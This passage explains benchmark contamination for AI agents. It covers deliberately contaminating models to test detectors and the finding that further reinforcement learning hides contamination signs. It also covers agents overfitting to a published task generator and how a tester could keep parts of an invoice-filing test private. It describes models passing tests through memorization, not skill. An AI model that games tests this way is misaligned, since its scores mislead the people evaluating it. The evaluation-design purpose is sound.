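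Deliberately contaminating a model can show whether a test detects memorization. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained some models on test questions about images and then altered the questions and images. Scores fell by up to about 46% for these models and stayed comparatively stable for clean ones. A tester could likewise train an open-weight agent on the invoice tasks and then run the renaming test. If the test can't distinguish the contaminated agent from a clean one, a pass from a commercial agent is only weak evidence that it hasn't memorized the tasks.

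Software that looks for signs of contamination cannot replace knowledge of the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that further reinforcement learning, which developers routinely apply to their models, makes those signs harder to detect.

### Training on a published test

Once the tester publishes the program that renames the office, developers can use it to produce unlimited training examples. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate fresh variations, partly because an agent can't look up the answers online. But an agent can still overfit to the generator, as the Frogs agents did to theirs.

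Such training can bring real improvements. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) presents a set of disturbances for tool-using agents and a training method that randomizes conditions. Simulated server errors lowered the success rate of an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model by 30 points when it was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and by 17 points when it was trained with the randomized version. The second agent handles these errors better, but testing how far the skill extends requires errors from another source.

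The invoice tester could publish the method and a few examples, and keep the word lists, folder layouts and most of the tasks private. They could also leave one kind of change out of the published program, such as sorting the folders by month instead of by type of expense. An agent that handles every new set of names but fails when the folders are sorted differently may have learned to expect renaming without learning to read the filing rules.
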